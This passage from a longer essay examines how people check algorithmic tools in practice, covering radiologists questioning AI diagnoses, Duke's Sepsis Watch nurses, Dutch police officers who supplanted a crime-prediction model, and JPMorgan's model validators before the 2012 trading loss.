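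The tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without an explanation, which left radiologists in all three departments less certain than before. Only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly worked the AI's results into their conclusions. They used what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", relating the AI's result to their own and working out why the two differed. Radiologists in the other two departments either regularly ignored the AI or accepted its result without much thought.

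Ignoring a tool and accepting its results without thought both save the effort of questioning it. Questioning the AI took a lot of time from radiologists who were already overstretched, and an organisation that adds an AI tool to save time is unlikely to have budgeted for this work. A checking specialist could supply that time. However, the tool would not explain its results to the specialist either, so the specialist would have to build an independent case for or against each one.

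These radiologists used the AI, and checking it was only part of their job. The study examined how they worked, so it does not establish that the lung cancer group made more accurate diagnoses, since a radiologist who questions the AI's output can still reject a correct result.

### Who keeps watch after launch

Checking matters most once a tool is in use, because its performance can change. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review of AI in hospitals, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool followed for 19 weeks after deployment. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged about 0.70 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. A voice-based system for monitoring patients completed 94% of its questions about daily activities but under 10% of those about treatment, so someone who checked only the first kind would have thought it was working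 well.

Clinicians may have little formal role in this monitoring. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an unnamed review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. This is too little evidence to support Yesil's claim that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", because 12 studies is a small number and researchers who write up a launch may not describe what happened later.

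Results were less bleak in a national sample of American hospitals cited in the 2026 review of hospital AI. In 2024, 58.1% of them monitored AI after putting it into use, although most of those had no continuous check for a gradual decline in performance. Both findings can be true, because a hospital may have analysts who track a tool's accuracy every quarter but no clinician whose job is to question its output on the ward.

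Research on this stage is now called "algorithmovigilance", a term modelled on "pharmacovigilance", the tracking of drugs after they go on sale. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) set out to map the evidence on it in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

Some hospitals already have a post that could take on the work. In the English health service, clinical safety officers, who are clinicians responsible for the safety of health software, will be among those testing a new checklist for AI tools. The checklist was developed at George Eliot Hospital and is described in *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026). Its developers want independent local teams to fill it in, and plan to study whether the gaps it identifies predict later problems. Until then, they advise using it to structure a discussion, not as a score for deciding whether to go live. It is also designed for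 use before implementation, so it would largely miss the period that worries Yesil.

Where a human check continues, it changes how other people treat the AI. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* is a 2026 interview study of an AI program that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. The primary care doctors interviewed accepted the program on condition that radiologists stayed involved. One called the radiologist's review "a safety net for all of us". Another was comfortable trusting the AI for a first sorting because the radiologist would "still double-check". The doctors also valued sharing legal responsibility with the radiologists.

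This is reasonable as long as the radiologist reads each image as carefully as before, but the primary care doctors can't easily check this. If the hospital later gave its radiologists half the time per image, on the grounds that the AI had already sorted them, the doctors would probably trust the program just as much.

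## The nurses who ran Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital

In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina started using a deep-learning model to find patients with sepsis in its emergency department. Nurses elsewhere in the hospital watched the model's output on a tablet and phoned the emergency doctor when it flagged a patient. The doctors did not see the output. Unlike a ward pharmacist, who joins the doctors before they decide, these nurses interrupted from a distance to discuss patients they had not met.

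Sepsis is an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), a case study by the team that built Sepsis Watch, reports that about one in five patients admitted to the hospital developed sepsis, and about one in ten of those died during their stay. Early treatment matters, but there is no single agreed way to diagnose sepsis, and experts who review the same cases often disagree.

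Duke had trouble treating sepsis as well as detecting it. The US agency that runs Medicare makes hospitals report how often they complete a "bundle" of sepsis treatments and tests within three and six hours. Duke did poorly on this measure, and its clinicians thought staff usually recognised sepsis but failed to follow up.

The hospital had already tried an automated warning in the patient record. It popped up more than 100 times a day for some patients, staff cancelled 86% of the warnings, and patients did no better. Clinicians override drug alerts in much the same way. The team behind the new tool, Sepsis Watch, therefore decided that a nurse should screen its warnings and pass them on by phone.

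### How the tool and the telephone calls worked

The model used 86 variables from each patient's electronic record, including vital signs, laboratory results, earlier illnesses and drugs. Every hour it estimated the risk that the patient would meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. Separate software checked every five minutes whether the patient already met the criteria. The tablet showed black cards for patients who met the criteria and red cards for those with a risk score above 60%.

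For three months before the launch on 5 November, the team ran the system silently on live data. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay to check whether the threshold was sensible. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) reported in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that on an average day about 14 patients met the criteria and about 7 were at high risk.

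Only about one in five red flags was correct, so a nurse who telephoned about every one would mostly be calling about people who were not about to develop sepsis. *Learning to Detect Sepsis with a Multitask Gaussian Process RNN Classifier* (Futoma, Hariharan and Heller, 2017) had reported that 64% of the model's warnings were correct in early tests on past records of hospital inpatients. Those tests used different patients and a different threshold, so the model had not necessarily got worse.

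The nurses belonged to the rapid response team, which helps patients anywhere in the hospital whose condition is worsening. One of them carried the tablet for each 12-hour shift on top of other duties. When a black or red card appeared, the nurse reviewed the patient's chart and phoned the attending physician, the senior emergency doctor responsible for the patient. If the doctor agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse moved the card to a treatment list. According to Duke Health, this started timers for the steps due within three and six hours. The nurse followed up on any steps that had not been done, but could not diagnose or treat sepsis.

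Accounts differ on whether Duke planned the chart review. The 2019 case study says the nurses worked it out themselves so they could answer the doctors' questions. However, *Leveraging Deep Learning and Rapid Response Team Nurses to Improve Sepsis Management* (Sendak, Bedoya and colleagues, 2018), an abstract from before the launch, already describes nurses reviewing the record and examining the patient. The nurses apparently did not examine patients in practice, since they later described working only from a screen. Seeing the patient would have given them evidence that the model did not have.

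### Nurses calling senior doctors about a diagnosis

In a hospital, doctors normally make diagnoses and nurses act on them. Sepsis Watch required a nurse to call one of the most senior doctors in another department and raise a diagnosis that the doctor had not made. One nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" (Hao, 2023, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, reprinted from MIT Technology Review). The nurses and doctors often did not know each other because they worked in different parts of the hospital.

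The fullest study of these calls is *Repairing Innovation* (2020), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, published by the research institute Data & Society. The research at Duke lasted about two years, and Elish began it before Sepsis Watch launched. Elish (2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation in the emergency department and the cardiac intensive care unit. By the 2019 case study, the fieldwork had grown to 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation.

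Elish and Watkins argue that a new technology breaks existing arrangements, such as who tells whom what, and that somebody has to repair them before the technology can work. They call this "repair work", and at Duke the nurses did most of it. A passage quoted by McNealy (2020) in *Sepsis Watch in Practice* makes clear that repair work does not mean going back to how things were.

Nurses did some of the repair by timing their calls. They avoided calling just before a shift change, and often waited to discuss several patients in one area of the department in a single call. Hao reports that they decided to call only once a day, but this is probably a simplification, because a patient who needs antibiotics within three hours cannot wait for a daily call.

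Nurses also chose their words carefully and tried to be brief and polite. Some opened by asking how the doctor was or whether it was a good time, and could tell from the answer how busy the doctor was. Others mentioned a detail from the chart, such as a cough or a test already ordered, to show that they had done more than read out a score. Head nurses held pizza parties to build enthusiasm among their colleagues.

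In the four weeks before the launch, the project team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the departments, and the emergency department's medical director told the doctors to expect the nurses' calls. The team described Sepsis Watch as a tool to support staff and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in its presentations. Even so, in the first weeks some doctors asked the nurses who they were and whether the call was related to a lawsuit.

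Elish and Watkins also claim that this kind of labour is "rendered invisible and undervalued", because people who work on AI give credit mainly to those who invent and build systems. Royer (2020), in a summary also titled *Repairing Innovation*, concludes that hospitals should pay properly for it. Elish and Watkins's claim is more convincing about AI in general than about Duke, whose developers praised the nurses in print and created a full-time post for someone to work with frontline staff. Nurses told interviewers that they were proud of the role, and one preferred it to turning and cleaning patients on the unit. But the nurses could have been praised and enjoyed the work without receiving fair pay or extra staff for it.

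### What the doctors and nurses thought

Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven emergency doctors and eight rapid response nurses between January and April 2019. Department leaders had invited them to take part, four of the 15 had helped to develop the programme, and some of the researchers were inventors of the model. This might have made the answers kinder, though several doctors were blunt.

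The nurses trusted the model more than the doctors did. They had seen flagged patients turn out to have sepsis, and the project team sent them figures on how well the programme was performing. The doctors tended to remember its mistakes. One had at least two patients who went to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch, and said many of the false alarms were for patients with flare-ups of lung disease. Several doctors asked to see cases they had missed and the model had caught, which would have been a fair test of whether they needed it.

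One doctor complained that nurses would call to say a patient had been flagged about an hour after the doctor had ordered blood cultures, which test for infection. According to *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, a validation study of the model, the developers' definition of sepsis included an order for a blood culture. Ordering the test could therefore meet the last remaining criterion and trigger the call. In these cases the nurse was telling the doctor about a suspicion the doctor already had.

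The doctors preferred a telephone call to a pop-up. They said human interruptions caused less alarm fatigue and got their attention at once. They still disliked being interrupted, especially when the call contained nothing new. A doctor who took a call also had to find the patient's other doctor and nurse to pass the message on. Duke later had the rapid response nurse ring the patient's bedside nurse directly about treatment that was still outstanding.

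A nurse might also wait an hour or two to reach a doctor who was resuscitating somebody. Some nurses held off calling until more results came in, because they were uncomfortable ringing about a patient with almost nothing in the chart. That was understandable, given how many red flags were wrong, but it shortened the early warning the model was supposed to provide.

Doctors sometimes asked why a patient was high risk, and the nurses could not tell them. The developers had given low priority to explaining the model's predictions, reasoning that sepsis has many causes and that its treatment is largely the same whatever the cause. That reasoning makes sense for choosing a treatment, but it didn't help a nurse who had to persuade a doctor that a stable-looking patient was in danger.

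The emergency doctors also thought they were already good at recognising sepsis, and that the tool would be more useful to trainees or smaller hospitals. This put the nurses in a weaker position than the ward pharmacist, whose expertise on drugs the doctors accept. One nurse thought a doctor would react badly to being pressed to start antibiotics by a nurse they didn't work with, and that it would be different if the nurses were in the emergency department. The pharmacists' success on ward rounds suggests that this nurse was right.

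### How much the nurses checked the model

The nurses did little to check the model's predictions. At first they had to call the doctor about every black or red card, whatever they thought of the chart, and they did not contest the doctor's answer. "They are the physician", one said, adding that she was only looking at a computer screen. The doctor, who could examine the patient, decided whether the model was right.

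The chart review gave nurses some independent evidence. One nurse looked mainly at emergency staff's notes, which could reveal something that the vital signs and test results did not. But the procedure directed the nurses' attention to patients the software had flagged, so they were poorly placed to catch the patients it missed, such as those who went to intensive care without a call.

After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call a doctor who had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. This spared doctors some redundant calls, but the doctor's judgement still settled the matter, and nurses still could not dismiss a red flag if they thought the model was wrong.

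The nurses did much more checking of the treatment. They watched whether colleagues had taken the blood samples and given the antibiotics, and rang again if they hadn't. One doctor imagined "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down, and thought the extra vigilance was partly a good thing. Dalton's foremen resented similar surveillance by staff officers. If Duke's clinicians were right that most failures came from poor follow-up, checking the treatment was probably the nurses' most useful work.

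The nurses therefore mainly relayed messages and chased doctors for replies, while also making up for the tool's poor fit with the emergency department. Unlike many specialists who check AI, they had a procedure that required the doctor to answer. A flagged patient stayed on the first list until the doctor told the nurse whether to treat, keep watching or rule out sepsis. A nurse who reached the doctor could expect a decision on each patient without outranking the doctor or winning an argument.

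### Whether patients did better

In the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*, a project leader wrote that the hospital completed the three-hour bundle twice as often during the six-month pilot as it had on average over the previous two years. HIMSS, a health-technology association, credits the programme with cutting Duke Health's sepsis mortality by 31%. Both organisations had reasons to present the programme favourably, since the institute built it and HIMSS was promoting its own scheme for rating hospitals' use of electronic records.

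The claimed doubling must refer to the official measure, which hospitals calculate by reviewing a random sample of charts. In the six months before the launch, March to August 2018, 50.9% of emergency patients with sepsis had antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours, so that figure could not have doubled. The implementation study gives treatment times only from before the launch, so it cannot show how much sooner patients got antibiotics afterward.

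The 31% fall in mortality is hard to interpret because it could partly reflect a change in which patients were counted as having sepsis. Of the 1,377 patients with sepsis in those six months, 122 (8.9%) died in hospital. A 31% fall from that level would mean about 38 fewer deaths among the same number of patients, which would be a large improvement. But some doctors said that after a call they ordered tests sooner, even when they did not believe the model's prediction. If they also ordered more blood cultures, more patients with mild illness would have met the developers' definition of sepsis, and the death rate among patients with sepsis would have fallen even if just as many people died.

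A controlled trial could have dealt with this problem. The 2017 paper on the model refers to an expected randomised trial, but the team later chose to compare patients before and after the launch. The team feared that the few trained nurses would apply their new habits to patients in a comparison group, and thought a randomised trial across several hospitals could come later. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists the study as completed, with 32,003 patients in a single group, but gives no outcomes.

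Even a real improvement would not show whether the nurses or the model caused it, because both were introduced at the same time, along with training, weekly compliance reports and monthly meetings at which senior staff discussed treatment failures. Elish and Watkins wondered whether care improved because the nurses' calls kept sepsis in the doctors' minds, rather than because of the app's alerts. This is plausible because, on an average day, about twice as many patients met the fixed criteria as the deep-learning model rated high risk, so nurses with a much simpler program could have made many of the same calls.

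The failure of the earlier pop-ups is weak evidence that software achieves little without nurses, because the pop-ups used a cruder warning score than Sepsis Watch and also delivered it differently.

Duke's plan for the roll-out contained a better comparison. In the first phase, nurses would recommend treatment and the emergency team would order it. In the second, nurses could place orders themselves under an agreed protocol, and frontline staff would get reports on their own performance. Both phases would use the same model, so a difference in results would have been some evidence of the value of giving nurses more authority, although the reports could also have affected the results. The implementation study contains no clinical results from either phase.

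### The tool and the role since the pilot

The pilot ended on 5 May 2019, and Sepsis Watch reached Duke's two community hospitals the next month, with procedures adapted to each. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) includes the expansion of "Sepsis Watch 2.0" into Duke Regional Hospital, one of those two hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on patients at another health system, Summa Health. A related model that predicts when adult patients will deteriorate went live at Duke in May 2025 and was spreading through its hospitals by April 2026, according to the institute.

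It is unclear whether rapid response nurses still telephone the emergency doctors in 2026, or whether the new version of the software sends its warnings some other way. At least one doctor in Sandhu's interviews regarded the calls as temporary. The doctor compared the nurses to air traffic controllers and said the hospital would use them "until we figure out a way to do it through the computer interface".

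On this view the nurses substituted for a better interface. Duke put about 8,000 hours of staff time into the project and redesigned the app within months of the launch, so it was not using the nurses to avoid the expense of improving the interface. A better interface might have spared doctors the calls that told them nothing new, but it is less likely to have replaced the nurse who rang about a late antibiotic, because staff had cancelled so many of the old pop-ups.

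## Intelligence officers and crime prediction in the Dutch police

A group of intelligence officers in the Dutch police began in much the same position as the nurses at Duke, who had to pass on their model's warnings even when they thought a warning was wrong. The officers relayed a model's crime predictions to managers who outranked them. Eventually, without the managers ever noticing, they replaced the predictions with their own advice.

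*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022), published in Organization Science, describes how this happened. Lauren Waardenburg did the fieldwork from October 2016 to April 2019 and included a version of the study in her doctoral thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021). She spent 565 hours observing the intelligence department of one police station in a large city and conducted 33 interviews with intelligence officers, data scientists, managers and patrol officers. She also did some of the department's work herself and eventually showed new intelligence officers how to use the system. Most of the detail comes from that one station, although she heard officers from other stations describe similar problems at regional and national meetings.

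### The system and its go-betweens

The Crime Anticipation System, or CAS, divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and estimated how likely a crime such as burglary was in each. The version that Waardenburg studied used 47 variables, of which 28 described past crime and 19 described the residents and their homes. It combined them by logistic regression, a standard statistical method:

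log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₄₇*x*₄₇

Here *p* is the probability of a crime, each *x* is a variable, such as the number of burglaries in the last two weeks, and each *b* is a weight that the model learned from three years of records. Squares with a high enough probability appeared in colour on a map.

Police managers decided where to send patrols, but they did not want to use the crime prediction software. One told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." The data scientists worked in a different building, rarely spoke to the managers and saw no need to, so someone else had to pass the predictions on to the managers.

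Intelligence officers had until then searched police databases for colleagues, a low-status back-office job that required no knowledge of technology or police work. Evaluators from the Dutch police academy, who followed a trial of CAS, thought these officers could make the predictions useful. The officers were to update a prediction after local events such as a burglar's arrest, add context, and explain why the risk was high. The data scientists agreed, but assumed the officers could do all this without understanding the model. The officers therefore had to explain predictions from a map that did not show the reasons for them.

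### From passing on predictions to replacing them

Waardenburg divides what followed into three roles, which she calls messenger, interpreter and curator.

As messengers, the officers typed every prediction into a document. To cover a week, they selected 168 entries from a drop-down menu, and the work could at first take a day or two. They assumed that the managers would know the reasons behind the predictions. The managers found the lists too long and ignored them.

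The officers then tried to become interpreters. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show why a square had turned red, but the data scientists told them that the mathematics was probably beyond human reasoning. The officers got a list of the variables, but no information about which ones mattered for a particular prediction.

So the officers investigated the police records themselves. They wondered, for example, why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning. Residents who come home from work to find a break-in can only tell the police that it happened between, say, 08:00 and 18:00. The officers worked out that the data scientists must be using the start of this period as the time of the crime, so an afternoon burglary would count as a morning one. They suggested a different calculation. The data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method".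 When an officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries in places where cars were not allowed, a data scientist insisted that the place was a parking area.

The intelligence officers had more success with their police colleagues. They went over printed predictions with these colleagues and learned that managers wanted short, concrete advice. The officers cut the average of 56 predicted locations to two and the 28 time slots to five, deleted predictions that made no sense to them, and added details such as outdated locks or the names of possible suspects. Managers liked this and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of regular management meetings.

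Finally, as curators, the officers largely put CAS aside. They had a tool built in Excel that helped them sort police reports and find past patterns, using a weighted average of the possible times of each crime. It made no predictions, so the officers made them using their own judgement. Some still looked at CAS afterwards to see whether its predictions matched theirs. Their advice to managers shrank to a single slide, with no mention of how they had arrived at the advice, and their head of department wanted to keep it that way.

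### Why an opaque tool raised their standing

The managers believed in CAS without understanding it, and assumed the intelligence officers understood it. One manager said he expected a recommendation to be valuable because people who knew about CAS had thought about it. The officers could not inspect the model either, but they had at least looked at the map, which made them the experts by comparison. CAS probably also got them into the management meetings, since managers had scheduled the 20 minutes to make its predictions more central. The officers already had a place in those meetings by the time they stopped relying on CAS.

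Because the intelligence officers didn't understand the model, they had to study police records and talk to police officers. This also helped them, since it gave them something useful to say that didn't depend on CAS.

Waardenburg attributes the substitution to the opacity of learning algorithms, which she treats as a limit the officers could not overcome. This is less convincing for CAS than it would be for a large neural network, because in a logistic regression a data scientist can multiply each weight by the value for a given square and list the largest contributions. One intelligence officer asked for almost exactly this, saying that even a top three would be something. The list would not have revealed the causes of burglary, and overlapping variables can make individual weights misleading. But another officer only wanted to know whether a prediction came from past crimes or from facts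 about the residents, which a top three would often have shown. In the first case he would suggest a patrol, and in the second he would suggest warning residents to improve their locks.

Much of the opacity therefore came from how the police had organised the work. The managers could also have discovered the substitution without understanding the model, by comparing the officers' slide with the map, but they were checking their phones during the presentations.

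### Influence without a measure of accuracy

Managers usually allocated patrols as the intelligence officers advised. The officers therefore succeeded at the second of the three steps between an error and its correction, getting people to act on their advice. Nobody knew how well they did at the first step, telling good predictions from bad ones. Doctors also accepted nearly all of the ward pharmacist's advice, but researchers in that case counted injuries to patients as well.

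Some of the edits were probably improvements. An officer could take into account that the police had arrested a burglar on Monday, which was information CAS did not have. The objection to the start times was also sensible, although only a test could show whether the officers' weighted average was better. Other edits are more doubtful. The officers removed burglary predictions for areas with no burglary the week before, but the model already took recent burglaries into account. They were therefore counting the same fact twice, and overruling the model precisely where its other variables indicated a risk.

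Human checks can remove safeguards as well as add them. The police had kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling, but the officers added suspects, sometimes with a name and a photograph, because managers had asked for them. This was a problem regardless of how the additions affected accuracy.

While the officers were acting as interpreters, the station won a national award for the largest reduction in burglaries, 47% in a year, and managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. But some station has to have the largest fall in any year, and Waardenburg notes that burglars may have been moving to cybercrime. Even if the new way of working did reduce burglary, the figure doesn't separate the effect of CAS from that of the people editing its predictions.

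### Feedback that would have settled it

The officers could have tested whether their editing helped by saving the two locations they recommended each week and the two that CAS ranked highest. After a year they would have had 104 of each. If burglars had struck in 30 of the officers' locations and 15 of the model's, the editing would probably have been worth the effort. If burglars had struck in 15 of each, the officers could have skipped the editing and recommended the model's top two.

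Patrols complicate the comparison, because a patrol that scares off a burglar makes a correct prediction look wrong. To correct for this, the police would have had to record where patrols actually went and leave a random selection of the recommended locations without extra patrols. They could not patrol everywhere anyway, which makes this less negligent than it sounds.

Predictions are simpler to check where patrols mostly ignore them. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared crime reports in Plainfield, New Jersey, with predictions made for the town's police by Geolitica, formerly PredPol, whose software had inspired CAS. It found that the software predicted crimes very poorly. Patrols can hardly have distorted this result, because officers reported visiting only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations. Crime reports are an imperfect standard, since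 Americans reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police in 2022. Underreporting matters less when comparing two lists of predicted locations for the same town, provided that residents of the places on both lists are about equally likely to report a crime.

### What the Dutch evaluations measured

The police academy's evaluation, *Predictive policing* (Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst, 2017), comes closest to providing this feedback. It reports that in Amsterdam the 3% of squares with the highest risk contained 13.5% of burglaries, 4.5 times as many as expected by chance. It could not establish whether CAS did as well for the four teams in the national trial, and did not compare the predictions before and after officers worked on them.

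In the trial, the intelligence officers mostly added facts about earlier burglaries that confirmed the prediction. They distrusted CAS but also found its predictions unsurprising. Mali and colleagues doubted that human estimates deserved more trust than the model's, since officers who plan from past crimes are doing informally what CAS does explicitly. They still recommended giving the local intelligence officer a stronger position, clearer instructions and better analytical skills. At the station Waardenburg studied, the intelligence officers got the stronger position, but she describes no check on the quality of their analysis.

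The trial gave no sign that predictive policing reduced burglary. Compared with the same six months a year earlier, burglaries fell by 5.2% to 8.9% in three of the teams and rose by 8.6% in the fourth, while the national figure fell by 13.9%. Four teams are too few to prove that predictive policing did not work, and most of them used the predictions only to direct extra patrols. The evaluation recommended that the police record what they did in response to predictions and enter this into CAS, which would have made later tests much easier.

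The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022) reviewed nine government algorithms and found that CAS did not meet all of the court's requirements. The trade publication Computable reported that only three of the nine did, and that the others had problems ranging from poor monitoring of performance to bias and weak security. The government later objected, in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that police data fall under a different privacy law from the one the auditors had applied. The review does not show whether the intelligence officers improved the predictions.

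The police stopped using CAS in December 2025, after ten years. Its entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms used by the Dutch government, is titled *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* and describes a simpler model than the one Waardenburg saw. This model used recent incidents and the number of known suspects living nearby. The section on human intervention explains that staff combined the results with other police information and turned them into a recommendation. The entry thus presents the officers' work as a safeguard, although no published evaluation had tested it.

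Members of parliament asked about CAS after the newspaper NRC reported in February 2026 that the police had quietly dropped it. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the justice minister acknowledged that its exact operational value was unclear, though he thought it had helped several teams. CAS no longer met the standards that the police now set for their algorithms, and they had concluded that repairing it would take more effort than it was worth. The data scientists had not accepted that the faults the intelligence officers reported were faults, and there is no sign that the police had kept the officers on to avoid the effort of repairing CAS.

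### Whether formal authority would have helped

The intelligence officers could not make the data scientists explain a prediction or correct a start time. Research on AI projects suggests that people can get knowledge from experts without formal authority, so the officers may not have needed it.

*Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran) follows AI developers at a large fashion company over four years. The developers needed to learn from store managers, finance managers and the people who allocate stock, but had no authority over any of them. They succeeded in one project and failed in another, and since they lacked authority in both, that lack cannot explain the difference. They did better when it was clear whose job the task was, when the task was central to the experts' work, and when the experts all did it in much the same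 way. These conditions made the right people easier to find and concentrated the knowledge in fewer places.

The study includes no project in which the developers had authority, so it does not show that authority is useless. Narayanan and colleagues do draw on earlier research to give reasons to doubt its value. Orders can backfire, and experts may see a complaint to their boss as telling tales. Experts may also hide what they know because they fear a machine will replace them, or they may be unable to put it into words.

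The comparison with the fashion company is loose, because its developers were trying to get knowledge from users, whereas the Dutch intelligence officers were trying to get it from developers, but it still fits fairly well. Explaining individual predictions was peripheral to the data scientists' work, which also included building counter-terrorism systems, and they met the intelligence officers about twice a year. Police officers, however, were close at hand and knew the neighbourhoods as part of their job.

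According to VU Amsterdam's summary of a study by Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, the developers of an AI hiring system went back and forth between excluding experts' knowledge from the system and including it. The Dutch police's data scientists did not routinely reconsider their choices in this way, and nobody required them to investigate an error that an intelligence officer reported.

The officers would have needed only a limited power to change that, such as the right to a reasoned answer to each fault they reported and to a list of the variables behind each prediction. The data scientists could not object that the officers' fears were about their own jobs, or that the weights were too tacit to write down. Giving the officers authority over the managers would have been much riskier, because the managers would have had to follow advice that might have been worse than the map.

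## Model validators in banks and JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

Banks give the people who check their models much more power than the Dutch intelligence officers had, who could not get a reasoned answer when they reported a fault in the crime model. A model validator tests the statistical models that a bank's traders, lenders and accountants rely on, and in many banks nobody may use an important model until the validators approve it. In January 2012, validators at JPMorgan Chase had this power over a new model that measured trading risk. They noticed a serious weakness but approved the model anyway, and the portfolio it measured went on to lose at least $6.2 billion.

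### What a validator does

A bank's model might estimate how likely a borrower is to default, what a complicated security is worth or how much a portfolio could lose in a day. Validators read the developer's documentation, question the assumptions, vary the inputs and compare the results with those of another model. They also back-test the bank's model by comparing its forecasts with what later happened.

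Model validators usually work in a separate group that reports to the bank's risk executives, so the head of the trading desk does not decide their pay or promotion. This protects their independence, but they lack the familiarity that Eastern's radiation officers gained from doing chores in the laboratories. Validators also check the model rather than each result, unlike the junior lawyer who looks up every citation. One good objection can therefore correct thousands of outputs, but the validator is unlikely to be there when a trader misuses one.

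### Effective challenge

For fifteen years, American banks took their standards for validating models from the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers generally call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the letter in which the Federal Reserve issued it.

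Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and "produce appropriate changes". The regulators thought effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence.

Validators have the right incentives if they have no stake in whether the model passes, and if the bank pays and promotes them for the quality of their criticism. The regulators valued independence only as a way to secure these incentives, and wanted banks to judge it by what validators did and achieved as well as by whom they reported to. Competence requires technical skill and good knowledge of the business that uses the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing within the bank and senior managers' support.

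The Federal Reserve and OCC also suggested that a bank could demonstrate its validators' influence by pointing to actual cases where validation had changed a model or its use. Any organisation that has someone checking its AI could keep a list of such cases. A short list would not prove that colleagues ignore the checker, since the system might be good, but a checker who has raised forty objections and changed nothing clearly lacks influence.

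Under the guidance, if validators found significant deficiencies in a model, the bank was to forbid its use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. If they were too severe to fix, the bank was to reject the model. The regulators did not think banks could leave these decisions to the model's users, who are less likely to challenge a result that favours them.

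They also warned against working around a bad model instead of repairing it. If staff often override a model's output, or if their overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. Cautious adjustments to a model's output were acceptable but "not an excuse to avoid improving models". By this standard, the Dutch police should have treated their officers' constant editing of crime predictions as a reason to investigate the software.

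### A new model for a unit over its limit

JPMorgan's Management Task Force published its report on the loss in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March.

The first report came from the bank's task force, whose members worked for one of the people it assessed, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, noticed that the report's views on Dimon matched "the conclusions he himself has reached", and suggested that this might be flattery, though the report did say that Dimon could have better tested what he was told. Their reporting to Dimon is a good reason to be wary of how the report divides the blame among executives, but less of a reason to doubt its account of the model, which is detailed and embarrassing to the bank. In a regulatory filing, JPMorgan Chase said that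 many of the actions its regulators had ordered in January 2013 were consistent with the task force's recommendations.

The losses occurred in the Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies seem likely to repay their debts. The portfolio had made about $400 million in late 2011 from a bet that paid off when a company went bankrupt. The positions became so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale.

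The bank limited the unit's value-at-risk, or VaR, which is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in twenty. A trader in the unit thought the existing VaR model was too conservative and wanted a new one. The mathematician who built it worked for the trading side of the unit, had never developed a VaR model before and did not get the help he asked for. He also ran the model after it was approved, so the unit both built and operated the model used to check its risk against the bank's limit.

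In mid-January 2012 the unit's VaR pushed the bank over its VaR limit of $125 million, and Dimon approved a temporary increase to $140 million. The request for the increase stated that a new model would soon reduce the unit's VaR by an estimated 44%. Senior managers were therefore counting on the model before the validators had finished reviewing it.

### What the reviewers saw and let pass

The validators belonged to the bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the investment office. People in that office pressed them to finish quickly. The task force found some evidence that the validators sped up their review as a result, and thought they may have become more willing to overlook practical flaws.

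The validators concentrated on the model's method and on test results the unit supplied. They asked for only limited back-testing and did not analyse the results closely enough. They did notice that the calculation relied on someone copying and pasting data through a series of spreadsheets, which they described as "error prone". The Federal Reserve and OCC had warned only the previous year that spreadsheets were particularly risky.

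The reviewers approved the model at the end of January on the understanding that the unit would automate the process. According to the task force, the reviewers had no basis for believing the unit could do so on the agreed timetable. The unit never automated the process, and neither the reviewers nor the unit's own risk managers checked later whether it had.

After the model was approved, the unit's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the limit breach without the traders having to sell anything.

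Only after the losses did the reviewers find a mistake in one of the formulas. The model's builder had meant to express each change in a rate as a fraction of the average of the old and new rates:

intended change = (*new* − *old*) / ((*new* + *old*) / 2)

The spreadsheet divided by the sum instead:

calculated change = (*new* − *old*) / (*new* + *old*)

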